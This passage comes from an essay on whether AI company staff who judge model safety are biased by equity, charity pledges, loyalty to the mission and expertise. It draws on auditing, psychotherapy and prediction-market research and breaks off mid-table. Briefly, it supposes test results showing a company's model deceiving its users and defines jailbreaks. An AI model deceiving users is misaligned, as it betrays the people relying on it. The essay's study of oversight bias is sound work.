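Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and asked for research that could rule out other explanations. One possible explanation is that managers who know their share price is inflated may like paying staff in options simply because the options look more valuable than they are. Another is that fast-growing firms may grant more options and also be more tempted to exaggerate their results. Morris adds that the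 sample contains only firms that got caught, and that whistleblowers targeted only about 10% of them. The 78% figure therefore comes from comparing a large group with a group of perhaps 70 firms.

There is also a reasonable argument that employees with shares should be more willing to report fraud, since shareholders gain in the long run if someone stops it before it grows. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* makes this argument about executives, but notes that earlier findings, including those of Call and colleagues, suggest the opposite. This may be partly because the whistleblower's shares fall as soon as she speaks, while the benefits of honesty come later and go to whoever owns the shares by then.

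Even if Call and colleagues are right about the cause, their study shows only that stock options can keep employees quiet about things they know, such as a sale the company invented. It is therefore relevant to an AI researcher who has concluded that a safeguard doesn't work and must decide whether to press the point. It provides no evidence that owning shares would have stopped her from reaching that conclusion.

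In AI the two problems may be harder to separate than in accounting. A sale either took place or did not, but a worrying test result may be a fluke, and a researcher who would rather not raise it can tell herself that it probably is. She may believe this by the time she decides to say nothing. If so, protecting whistleblowers would help less than it does with fraud, because few people would think they had anything to report.

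### Should the people who judge the risk hold shares?

Without direct evidence, people close to the AI companies have argued the matter from principle and personal experience. Much of the argument came after Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) why he was leaving a philanthropic funder to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. Carlsmith thought AI might destroy humanity's future, and he acknowledged that holding equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially.

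Adam Scholl, who argues that AI companies should pay their risk evaluators in cash, asked Joe Carlsmith in the discussion below *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl called it a basic precaution that evaluators should not stand to lose huge sums by concluding that further training or release is unsafe. He considers this conflict much more extreme than owning shares in other AI companies, because staff have far more influence over their own company's value.

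The conflict can also affect people who don't work for the company. In 2024 Scholl asked a similar question of Holden Karnofsky, who was joining a think tank and was married to the president of a major AI company. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most to lose if governments paused AI development. Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, replied that his wife was not currently planning to sell all of her equity. Paying evaluators in cash would not remove a conflict that comes from a spouse's equity.

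Carlsmith agreed with Scholl that the conflict was real. He pointed out that equity can distort an employee's decisions even if her estimate of the danger is accurate. He nevertheless planned to take the equity for the time being, keep thinking about it, and give it up if his role or the situation changed.

Carlsmith's reasons were partly charitable, since he could give much of the money away. He also wanted security, the freedom to change career or fund his own projects, and the means to help his family. He said that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. That would make it easier to resign, but he would still be better off if the shares rose.

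Carlsmith was less sure what the general rule should be. A company could pay its safety staff entirely in cash and keep their total pay the same, which would remove this particular conflict. If the company won't do that, a safety researcher who refuses equity takes a very large pay cut. If many researchers refused equity, or were expected to, people who care about both safety and money might choose to build more powerful models instead. He also noted that an employee without equity may still fear for her salary if she annoys people.

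A company could cheaply pay the few people who run safety tests in cash instead of shares, but they often don't make the final decision. If its executives still held hundreds of millions of dollars in shares, the change would remove the conflict of interest only from the people with the least power. It could still improve the information that reaches the executives, and it would make it easier to recognise if they later ignored that information.

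### When a warning costs the speaker money

The best objection to cash pay is that shares make a warning more credible. If a researcher would lose money when her colleagues believed her warning that a model is dangerous, they have less reason to suspect her of exaggerating. A commenter in the same discussion thought this would matter most inside the company, where she could say that the news was bad for her equity as well as theirs. Outsiders are harder to convince, because many assume that frightening talk about AI is good for business. The commenter thought that a researcher speaking to them would do better to have no stake at all.

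The objection is sound as far as it goes, but it concerns only warnings. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous, and compare two evaluators:

- The evaluator with shares warns about 60% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones.
- The evaluator paid in cash warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones.

The first evaluator issues 12 correct warnings and 4 false ones, so when she warns, the chance that the model is dangerous is

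12 / (12 + 4) = 75%.

The second evaluator issues 18 correct warnings and 16 false ones, so only about 53% of her warnings are right. But 2 of the 66 models she clears are dangerous (about 3%), compared with 8 of the 84 that the first evaluator clears (nearly 10%).

These figures are assumed, and they include a bias that nobody has measured. They show that shares can make warnings more trustworthy while making reassurances less trustworthy. A company that mostly publishes reassurances should therefore care more about the second effect. In this example, cash pay leads to 12 extra false alarms in every 100 models. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a needless delay is compared with releasing a dangerous model, and the two evaluators' employer may disagree with everyone else about that.

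A social version of the objection is that a separate pay scheme could mark an evaluator as an outsider, and colleagues may listen more readily to someone they regard as one of them. This could matter a great deal if she has to persuade staff and managers. It would matter less if the company had decided in advance what to do at each level of risk, since it would then act on her estimate whether or not anyone liked her. But the present rules leave too much to judgment for a company to rely on that.

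### Is equity a small bias among larger ones?

Drake Thomas, who works on training Anthropic's models and holds equity in the company, admits he is biased but thinks critics are wrong to focus on equity. He attributes his bias to his social surroundings, his stable and prestigious job, his wish not to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being among those who know what is going on. He feels quite sure that the value of his equity adds only a "tiny tiny fraction" by comparison. He says he does not notice his shares affecting him when he argues internally for something that would cost Anthropic money, and he isn't sure he has ever thought about them in that setting.

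Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences their decisions, so the absence of such thoughts is poor evidence. The experiments by Moore and colleagues support this reply, because the buyers' agents in them noticed only a small part of their own bias. Thomas accepted that this was a risk and told readers they were entitled not to believe him. He also argued that if the value of his equity really steered him, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes. This behavioural evidence is better than introspection, but it is still weak. Many people who care a lot about money neglect their taxes, and an unconscious bias could affect his judgment without improving his financial planning.

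If Thomas cannot tell by introspection how much his equity affects him, he also cannot tell how much his friends affect him. The bargaining experiments somewhat support his ranking of the two, since the agents' side mattered more than their pay scheme, but the experiments involved only small groups and small sums.

Even if colleagues distort judgment ten times as much as shares do, a company might still do well to remove the shares first, because it can change a pay scheme more easily than it can change whom its employees spend their days with. One commenter in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argued roughly this, saying that safety staff should refuse equity and have an explicit plan for resisting the views of the people around them. Carlsmith had the outline of such a plan. He had published many of his views before joining, so others can compare his later opinions with them,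 and he meant to stay in touch with people who disagreed.

### Shares promised to charity

Thomas has made a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to charity, and he expected to donate most of the rest. This is firmer than the founders' pledge, but a fall in the share price would still hurt causes he cares about.

Anthropic's matching scheme can even increase the amount of money that depends on the share price. Thomas reports that the company adds three shares' worth for every share a relatively early employee donates, on up to half of her equity. Later employees get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. If an early employee with $3 million of equity pledges half of it, she keeps $1.5 million and her charities can expect $6 million, assuming the company's contribution rises and falls with the share price. If a safety finding then cuts the share price by 5%, she loses $75,000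 and the charities lose $300,000. Without the pledge, she would have lost $150,000 and the charities nothing.

Let w be the value she places on a dollar for her charities, compared with a dollar for herself. The pledge gives her more to lose if

75,000 + 300,000w > 150,000,

which is true whenever w is above one quarter. For a later employee who pledges the maximum, the same calculation gives one half. Someone who gives away most of her wealth probably values her causes more highly than that, so her pledge may strengthen the conflict. She may also find this version harder to resist. An employee who catches herself protecting her own fortune is likely to feel ashamed, but protecting money for malaria nets or safety research feels like a duty.

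Thomas agrees that donation-pledged money is a source of bias, but thinks his own shares hardly add to it. His colleagues plan to fund much the same causes with vastly larger holdings, so he would have about 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed if he owned no shares. This is a good defence of his decision to hold equity, but it makes the general problem worse, because an evaluator who shares her colleagues' charitable aims would keep the conflict even if the company paid her entirely in cash. An outside evaluator, or one with different aims, would not have this conflict.

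### A study that would help

No published study appears to compare the safety judgments of AI company staff by the size of their holdings. A simple survey would not be enough to establish whether holdings affect those judgments, because people with large stakes joined early, possibly because they were already more optimistic than the staff who joined later.

The jumps in share prices offer a way around this. If a company sets a new hire's grant in dollars and then converts it into shares, someone who joins just before the price rises gets many more shares than someone who joins in the same job just after. The two should otherwise be similar, if neither knew the rise was coming. Researchers could give both groups the same test results, with model and company names removed, and ask whether each model's safeguards were good enough. They would tell half the participants that a model came from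 their own company and the other half that it came from a rival. Outside experts with no stake would judge the same results to provide a benchmark.

The answers would help to separate the main explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Large holders are more lenient than small holders, but only towards their own company | Equity biases judgment, and more of it biases judgment more |
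| All staff are equally lenient towards their own company | Loyalty and social surroundings matter more, or any stake at all is enough |
| Staff are lenient towards every company's models | Selection of optimists, or a view shared across the industry |

A company could distinguish the two possibilities in the second row by offering to exchange its evaluators' shares for cash of equal value and choosing among the volunteers by lottery. Some months later, it would test winners and losers on the same files. If the winners were stricter than the losers, equity had been part of the problem. The lottery would also show whether people who say their shares don't affect them are right.

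If equity raised approval rates as much as working for the client raised the auditors', from 21% to 29%, a study would need about 455 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person judged ten files, each group would need at least 46 people, and probably two or three times as many, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A company with thousands of employees could find that many. It would have to let outsiders design the study and publish the result, since its own staff would otherwise be judging whether their shares affect their judgment.

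## Believing in the company's mission

An evaluator who sold her shares would still want the company to succeed if she believed in its mission. OpenAI, for example, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work better than people can) benefits humanity. *Mission identity* means treating such a mission, and one's own role in it, as part of who one is.

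Psychologists more often measure organisational identification, which is closely related to belief in a company's mission. *Leadership, religiousness, state ownership of an enterprise and unethical pro-organizational behavior* quotes one definition of it, a "perception of oneness with or belongingness to the organization". An employee can have one without the other, for example by believing in the mission but distrusting the organisation.

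One way to distinguish mission identity from other motives is to ask what would remove each one. A researcher loyal to her colleagues would follow them to a rival. Her fear of losing her job would fade if she had a good offer elsewhere, and her financial interest would mostly end if she sold her shares. If she identifies with the mission, she might still badly want the company to win after her friends had left, she had another offer and she had sold her shares. Most employees probably have several of these motives at once, which makes the motives hard to study.

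An auditor doesn't have to believe in a client's mission. She can dislike a manufacturer's shoes and still judge its accounts fairly, and her firm may audit its competitors too. Many people who join AI companies think the company's success would be good for the world, though nobody seems to have counted them. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic while believing that AI might destroy humanity's future. People who believe this are unlikely to join an AI company unless they expect to do some good there.

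### When a finding counts against one's own choices

An auditor who discovers an inflated asset has found someone else's mistake, but a researcher who concludes that her company's model is dangerous may have to ask whether she should have helped to build it. She may have turned down other jobs and spent years telling sceptical friends that hers was the responsible company, and some of those choices look worse if her finding is right. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of research on organisational identification, warns that people who can no longer separate themselves from their organisation may suppress their own disagreement with it.

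An AI company employee who learns of a finding that her company's model is unsafe can protect her choices by doubting the finding, which is ordinary motivated reasoning. She can also accept it and justify her work differently, replacing "this model is safe" with "it is better that we build it than that others do".

The second response is harder to detect because her safety assessment can stay accurate. The bias would be in her judgment of what the company should do about the danger, so an expert with nothing at stake who checked her estimate of the danger would find no bias in it. Many employees also held the second belief before they applied, so in their case it is a product of selection.

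### "Better us than others"

The argument may well be correct. It needs five premises:

1. If our company stopped, others would build equally powerful AI at about the same time.
2. Those others would be less careful than we are.
3. By staying at the front, we make everyone's AI safer, for example by developing methods that rivals copy.
4. We do not speed up the race enough to cancel that benefit.
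5. If any of this stopped being true, we would notice and change course.

Staff can test parts of each premise.

| Premise | What staff can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Others would build it | How far rivals lag behind | Whether rivals and governments would also slow down if the company stopped |
| 2. Others are less careful | Rivals' published safeguards, and tests of their released models | Rivals' unreleased models and private decisions |
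| 3. We make others safer | Whether rivals have adopted the company's methods | Whether they would have found them anyway |
| 4. We do not speed up the race | Whether rivals hurried after the company's releases | How fast they would have moved otherwise |
| 5. We would change course | Whether the company has written down what would make it stop | Whether it would obey those conditions under pressure |

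Most of what staff cannot check is what would happen without the company, which nobody can observe. They are also likely to overrate their own company on the second premise. A researcher sees her colleagues worry over a difficult result, but she sees only press releases from rivals, who may be worrying just as much.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the untestable parts. Suppose that the company's AI would carry a 5% chance of catastrophe and a less careful rival's AI an 8% chance. If the company stopped, there would be a 90% chance that the rival went ahead. Stopping would then leave a risk of

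0.90 × 8% = 7.2%,

so it seems better for the company to continue. But if the chance that the rival went ahead were only 50%, stopping would leave a risk of 4%, and the company should stop. The figures are assumed, and staff have no good way to find out which of the two chances is closer to the truth.

The calculation also assumes that the company would *replace* its rival. Usually both will build. If their risks are independent, the total is

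1 − (0.95 × 0.92) = 12.6%,

which is well above the 7.2% that would remain if the company stopped. To justify continuing, the company's influence would have to cut the rival's risk from 8% to about 2.3%. The third premise therefore has to do most of the work, and "we are more careful than they are" is not enough. (The calculation ignores the benefits of AI, which might justify some extra risk.)

Bad news may not weaken the argument for staying in the race. If tests show that the company's model deceives its users, a researcher can infer that rivals' models probably do the same, with less careful people in charge of them. Her inference is often reasonable, because the companies use similar methods. But an alarming result can then leave her just as sure that the company should carry on. It would help to ask her, before the tests, which result would change her mind. Even a sound argument for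 staying in the race doesn't show that the company should release a particular model this month instead of waiting for better safeguards.

### Evidence from auditors, employees and therapists

Auditors don't have to believe in their clients, but some become attached to them. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, found that among 252 practising auditors, those who identified more with a client were more likely to accept the client's preferred position. More experienced auditors, and those who identified more strongly with their profession, were less likely to do so. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, reported a similar pattern among 141 auditors at smaller Swedish firms.

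These results suggest the direction of the bias in AI companies but not its size. Neither study assigned auditors to identify with a client, so auditors may have grown attached to clients because they often agreed with them, rather than the reverse. Herda and Lavelle found in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting* that identifying with a client and being committed to it had opposite effects on auditors' objectivity. A survey that only asked AI staff how attached they felt to their employer could mix these two kinds of attachment and find no effect.

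The result about professional identity is more encouraging because it suggests that one loyalty can restrain another. But Bauer notes in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience* that, according to social identity theory, a strong professional identity protects judgment only when something brings it to mind. An AI researcher surrounded by colleagues who talk about the company's mission may get few such reminders.

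Identification can also lead people to do things they know are wrong. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) examined misconduct that employees commit to help their employer. In two field studies, employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more likely to commit it if they also believed strongly in returning favours. According to BYU News' *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, the researchers had suggested that a community activist might cut corners for a manufacturer proud of its social projects, and were surprised to find that believing in the company's mission was not enough by itself to lead to misconduct.

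Later research found a weak overall link between identifying with an employer and misconduct on its behalf. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples totaling 8,861 people and estimated a correlation of 0.188. If both follow a bell curve, about 56% of people who identify more than average would also be above average in such misconduct, compared with 44% of the rest.

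Self-interest seems to predict misconduct on a company's behalf better than devotion does. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) compared traits and attitudes linked to self-interest with others linked to a wish to help. The average correlation with misconduct was 0.33 for the first group and 0.09 for the second. Some of what looks like sacrifice for the company may therefore be an attempt to advance one's own career there.

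This is relevant mainly to an AI employee who lies or keeps quiet about a danger she has recognised, and much less to one who sincerely misjudges it. It also suggests that belief in the mission could be riskier when a company treats its staff very generously, because they may feel indebted to it.

Psychotherapy researchers are the closest parallel to sincere AI researchers. They often test therapies they developed or prefer, a preference known as *researcher allegiance*. In *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013) pooled 30 meta-analyses, each combining many studies, and found a correlation of 0.262 between a researcher's allegiance to a therapy and how well the therapy did.

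In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested whether researchers' allegiance to a therapy predicts results only because researchers prefer the therapies that work best. They used 29 comparisons between versions of trauma therapy that were about equally effective, where allegiance should have predicted nothing if it only reflected real differences. Allegiance explained 12% of the variation in results.

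*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) examined 240 trials from 30 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. It compared trials whose authors had a personal tie to the therapy with those whose authors had none.

| Trials | Therapy's relative odds of success when the authors had a tie, compared with no tie | 95% confidence interval |
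|---|---|---|
| All | 1.31 times | 1.03 to 1.66 |
| An author developed the therapy and also supervised or trained the therapists | 2.39 times | 1.15 to 4.99 |
| Nobody assessed whether therapists delivered the therapy as intended | 1.54 times | 1.01 to 2.35 |
| Somebody did assess this | 0.99 times | 0.62 to 1.56 |

An AI researcher who helps build a model and then runs its safety tests has a double role, much like the authors in the second row. Judging by the last two rows, it may help to have someone else check how the researchers ran the tests. But the intervals for those two rows are wide and overlap, so the difference between them could be chance.

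The results also vary more than the averages suggest. In 12 of the 30 reviews, the trials without a tie reported larger benefits than those with one, and a tie had no clear effect in trials of cognitive behavioural therapy. *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* found no link between allegiance and results in 17 trials. However, few of the researchers in those trials showed much allegiance, so the trials were not a strong test.

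Psychotherapy trials apply to AI company employees better than the other studies do, because they involve trained experts who probably believe what they report. They also suggest how belief could affect a result without anyone misreading it. A researcher who believes in a therapy may train the therapists better, so that it works better in her trial than it would elsewhere. Similarly, an AI model's score on a test for dangerous abilities depends on how hard the testers try to bring those abilities out. A tester who hopes for a low score may stop trying too early and then report the score honestly.

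Therapy researchers sometimes deal with the problem by letting each treatment's supporters plan and supervise their side of a trial. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* recommends this and treats allegiance as a human tendency, not a deliberate attempt to distort results. An AI company could similarly ask someone who thinks its model is dangerous to design half of the model's tests.

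### Could a safety mission make staff stricter?

A researcher who joined a company to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to look for danger that few auditors share. She may consider finding a serious flaw before release the high point of her career. If identifying with a mission works like identifying with a profession did in Bamber and Iyer's study, it should make her less willing to give the company the answer it wants.

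Staff can also hold their leaders to a public mission. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer asked a former employee, Rosie Campbell, about the huge amounts of computing power that the company obtained through deals with Microsoft. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she said commercial products needed it but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Campbell could criticise OpenAI by its own stated purpose, much as an auditor can criticise a client under accounting rules.

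Whether belief in the mission makes an employee stricter probably depends on whether she identifies with the goal of making AI safe or with the company. If she identifies with the goal, she would probably be willing to delay her own company's model and be pleased when a rival solves a problem first, whereas loyalty to the company would probably lead her to resist the delay and resent the rival's success. The argument that "it is better that we build it" makes the company's success a condition of making AI safe. An employee who fully accepts this argument may no longer be able to imagine that slowing the company down could serve that goal.

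### Critics have interests too

In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general to defend the company's restructuring plan. They claimed that many of OpenAI's most powerful detractors "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters", according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. This was a fair point about Musk, who helped found OpenAI and owns a rival, but it was less fair to the independent groups that also opposed the plan. One of them, Not For Private Gain, replied that no one who had signed its letters worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one.

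Critics without a rival company can still have something at stake. Obsolete's author was writing a book about the race to build AI, and safety charities raise money from donors who think AI is dangerous. A researcher who gave up a job over safety has a choice to defend, much as one who stayed does. Research on bias is affected too. In a 2013 study by Munder and colleagues, the link between allegiance and results varied in strength depending on whether the meta-analysts themselves favoured the idea that allegiance causes bias.

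Taking the midpoint between critics and company staff gives the right answer only if their biases are equally large. It is safer to give extra weight to people who say something that doesn't suit them, such as a critic who concedes that a safeguard works. The consequences of bias also differ, since a critic who exaggerates may cause a needless delay if the company listens, while overly optimistic staff may release a dangerous model.

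### Why did OpenAI's staff want Altman back?

Within days of Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, at least 725 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reports that the signatories accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees" and claimed the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Both sides therefore appealed to the mission, though the staff took it as a reason to save the company and the board apparently thought it could justify losing it.

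The staff also had money at stake in the planned share sale. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. That would have averaged about $1.3 million per employee if staff had been the only sellers.

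OpenAI's lawyers later denied that the staff had acted for money, saying there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". A former employee who had signed the letter told Obsolete that this was "a blatant lie". The former employee said people had millions of dollars at stake and had discussed on the company's messaging system how the crisis would affect the sale. But the same person said many colleagues didn't really trust Altman and had signed because they thought the company would otherwise die.

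Ilya Sutskever's signature is even harder to read as support for Altman. As a director, he had voted to dismiss Altman and had written the board a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

Employees' fear that the company would collapse doesn't show why they signed, because caring only about money or only about the mission would have been reason enough. In a collapse, they would have lost their shares, their teams and what many saw as the best chance of building AI well. Helen Toner, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, has said that some staff were also afraid he would retaliate if he came back.

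The letter is good evidence that the staff wanted to save the company, but poor evidence of their reasons. To separate their motives, researchers would need employees for whom those motives conflicted. They could compare staff who had shares to sell with recent recruits who had none, but only about 45 people did not sign, which is too few to show much, and some may just have been on holiday. The order of signatures would be more useful, since the first few hundred people to sign faced less pressure from colleagues than the last. If those with the most to sell had signed first, money would look more important. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

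### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This "better us than others" argument relies mainly on the first three premises.

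The main criticism is that a promise to stop only matters when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic dropped the promise while its models were becoming more powerful and its rivals were close behind, which is when keeping it was most likely to hurt. It also had competitors in 2023, so their existence alone can't explain the change. A better defence is that the promise was partly meant to encourage others to make it too, and it does less good if they don't. A company that sees its policy failing should be free to change it.

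Dropping the pledge was good for revenue too, but that is only weak evidence of bias. Suppose that a company whose judgment was sound would have dropped it with a probability of 70%, because the argument is fairly persuasive, and that a biased company would have done so with a probability of 90%. Someone who began by thinking that the two were equally likely should now put the chance of bias at

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%.

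These figures are assumed, but the increase will be small whenever an honest company would probably have made the same choice.

When the mission and revenue favour the same decision, nobody can observe which of them Anthropic would follow if they conflicted, and its own staff may not know either. Staff also have little reason to look for flaws in the argument for a decision that serves both. These are reasons for outside review even if nobody has shown that Anthropic was biased.

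Anthropic recognises part of this problem in its rules, which require the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on the danger from rivals. But the trustees presumably took the role because they support the mission, so they may find the argument as convincing as the staff do. A better reviewer would doubt that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but have access to enough internal evidence to change their mind.

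## Does technical expertise protect against bias?

Auditors and doctors are experts too. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, accountants at one of the largest accounting firms leaned towards their client, so AI researchers would need more than expertise to be better judges.

An AI researcher does know her subject in a way that few auditors do. An audit partner works largely from records that the client's staff show her, whereas the researcher may have trained the model herself. Her knowledge could affect her judgment in three ways:

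- It could reduce random error, so that she misreads fewer results in either direction.
- It could reduce bias, because someone who understands exactly what a test measures has less room for wishful interpretation.
- It could supply better arguments for a conclusion she already wants. A researcher who knows forty ways in which a test can go wrong always has a reason to discount an alarming result.

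Hardly anyone disputes that experts make fewer random errors. A beginner, for example, may think a model is harmless when the testing software has crashed. But experts' accuracy can make any remaining bias harder to notice, because colleagues learn to trust someone who is usually right.

Researchers agree less about whether expertise protects against bias. In Bamber and Iyer's survey, more experienced auditors were less likely to accept the client's preferred position. Experience may have helped them resist, but it may also be that auditors who gave in too easily left the profession early.

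### Are clever people less biased?

Most of the relevant research measures intelligence or skill with numbers, so it applies only indirectly to professional expertise. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described common errors of judgment to participants, then asked how prone they and other people were to each one. Most people think they are less prone than others, a tendency psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. Participants with higher cognitive ability had larger blind spots, but they did not generally do better on the study's tests of those errors.

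The *New Yorker* reported research by West and his co-authors as a finding that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on LessWrong, points out that they had twice written that most biases are less common among people of higher ability. They argued that ability does not help people see their own bias.

The bias blind spot is well established, but it is only weakly linked to ability. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) found the blind spot again in experiments with 969 people. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which 1,057 Americans and Canadians took a short intelligence test. The correlation between intelligence and the blind spot was 0.20 in each experiment, so ability accounted for only about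 4% of the variation in blind spots.

The second experiment also tested six biases directly. People with higher scores were less likely to let an arbitrary number sway their estimates, or to accept a bad argument because they agreed with its conclusion. But they were just as likely to show self-serving bias, which means taking credit for successes and blaming failures on circumstances. Of the six, self-serving bias may be the closest to what an AI company should worry about.

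Mandel and colleagues also doubt that the blind spot is entirely an error of self-knowledge. In a typical study, researchers tell participants that people tend to show a certain bias, then ask how biased the average person is. Participants may rate others as biased because they have just heard that people are. This would make the blind spot look larger than it is, but it would not show that experts are good at spotting their own bias. Mandel and colleagues cite surveys in which forensic experts thought bias was a problem among their peers but saw much less of it in their own work.

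Stanovich and colleagues (2013) reviewed research on *myside bias*, the tendency to evaluate and produce evidence in favour of one's existing opinions. They found that this bias had very little relation to intelligence. In one task, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and the more intelligent participants did this as much as the others.

The best-known evidence that ability can make bias worse comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

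| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

To judge whether the cream worked, participants had to calculate and compare proportions. The biggest number in the table, 223, made the cream seem effective at first glance. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get the right answer. Other participants saw the same kind of figures presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. Skill with numbers then helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and his co-authors concluded that numerate people rejected the tempting wrong answer only when they disliked it.

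An AI researcher could do the same with a table of test results, but the finding is shaky. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand contradicted it in a 2023 paper, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. So there is stronger evidence that ability fails to protect people from favouring their own side than that it makes them more biased. An AI researcher's technical ability therefore gives little reason to think she is either less or more biased.

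### When expert intuition deserves trust

Years of practice can still teach someone to judge well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when it does. Kahneman was known for documenting experts' errors, and Klein for studying firefighters and others whose quick judgments were often right. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for the available clues to predict what happens, and that the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

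AI company staff make some judgments that meet both conditions and others that meet neither.

| Judgment | Do clues reliably predict the outcome? | When does the judge learn whether she was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a jailbreak works | Fairly well, until the company changes the model or its filters | Usually within minutes |
| Whether a model can replace a researcher | Partly, but each new model has different strengths | After weeks or months, and colleagues may disagree about the result |
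| Whether a model might cause a catastrophe | Nobody knows, because there are no past cases to learn from | Perhaps never, or only when it is too late |

A *jailbreak* is a way of phrasing a request that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Someone who tries hundreds a week soon develops a sense of which will work, and her intuition deserves some trust. She gets much worse feedback on whether the safeguards are good enough overall, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week of failed attacks may mean only that she hasn't found one.

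Whether a model can replace a researcher is harder to judge. A manager can give a model one task and check the result, but research also involves choosing the problem and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong in an unexpected way. The sixteen employees who answered a survey on whether their company's model had crossed a threshold had plenty of experience with research and models, but they had never seen a model take over a whole job, so they had no earlier cases to test their judgment against.

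Someone who estimates the chance of a catastrophe can do a good job of listing the ways it could happen and checking whether the model has the abilities each one requires, but she has no track record to check her overall estimate against. If she says 1% and no catastrophe happens, that outcome would also have been likely if the true figure were 0.01% or 20%.

The same person may make all three judgments with equal confidence. Kahneman and Klein use the term *fractionated expertise* for skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others, a gap that experts may fail to notice. Auditors, one of their examples, may be good at checking hard data, such as money owed by customers, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

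A researcher with no way to check her estimates might err in either direction, so poor feedback isn't the same as bias. But without that check, any wish she has for a particular answer has more influence on her estimates, and she may never find out that it did.

### What Google's staff bet on

From April 2005 to September 2007, Google gave its staff unusually good feedback through an internal *prediction market*, in which employees bet play money on future events. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) analysed more than 70,000 trades by 1,465 employees in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. Cowgill had helped create the market while working at Google.

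Each market was based on a question with two to five possible answers, such as how many users Gmail would have by the end of the quarter. Employees could buy and sell shares in each answer. A share paid one unit of play money if the answer was correct and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.60 meant that traders collectively put its chance at about 60%. At the end of each quarter, Google converted winnings into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total.

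The markets covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals. About a third of the questions were for fun, but the rest gave researchers hundreds of judgments by employees about their own company, each with a correct answer. Such data are rare in studies of bias.

Prediction market prices were reasonably accurate overall but too optimistic about Google. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier draft, reports that on questions with two answers, shares in the better outcome for Google traded at 46% on average but lost an average of 26 percentage points. The better outcome therefore happened only about 20% of the time, weighted by the number of trades.

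The optimism depended on the subject:

| Subject of the bet | Average error in the price of the best outcome for Google | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether projects would finish on time | 24 points too high | Very unlikely |
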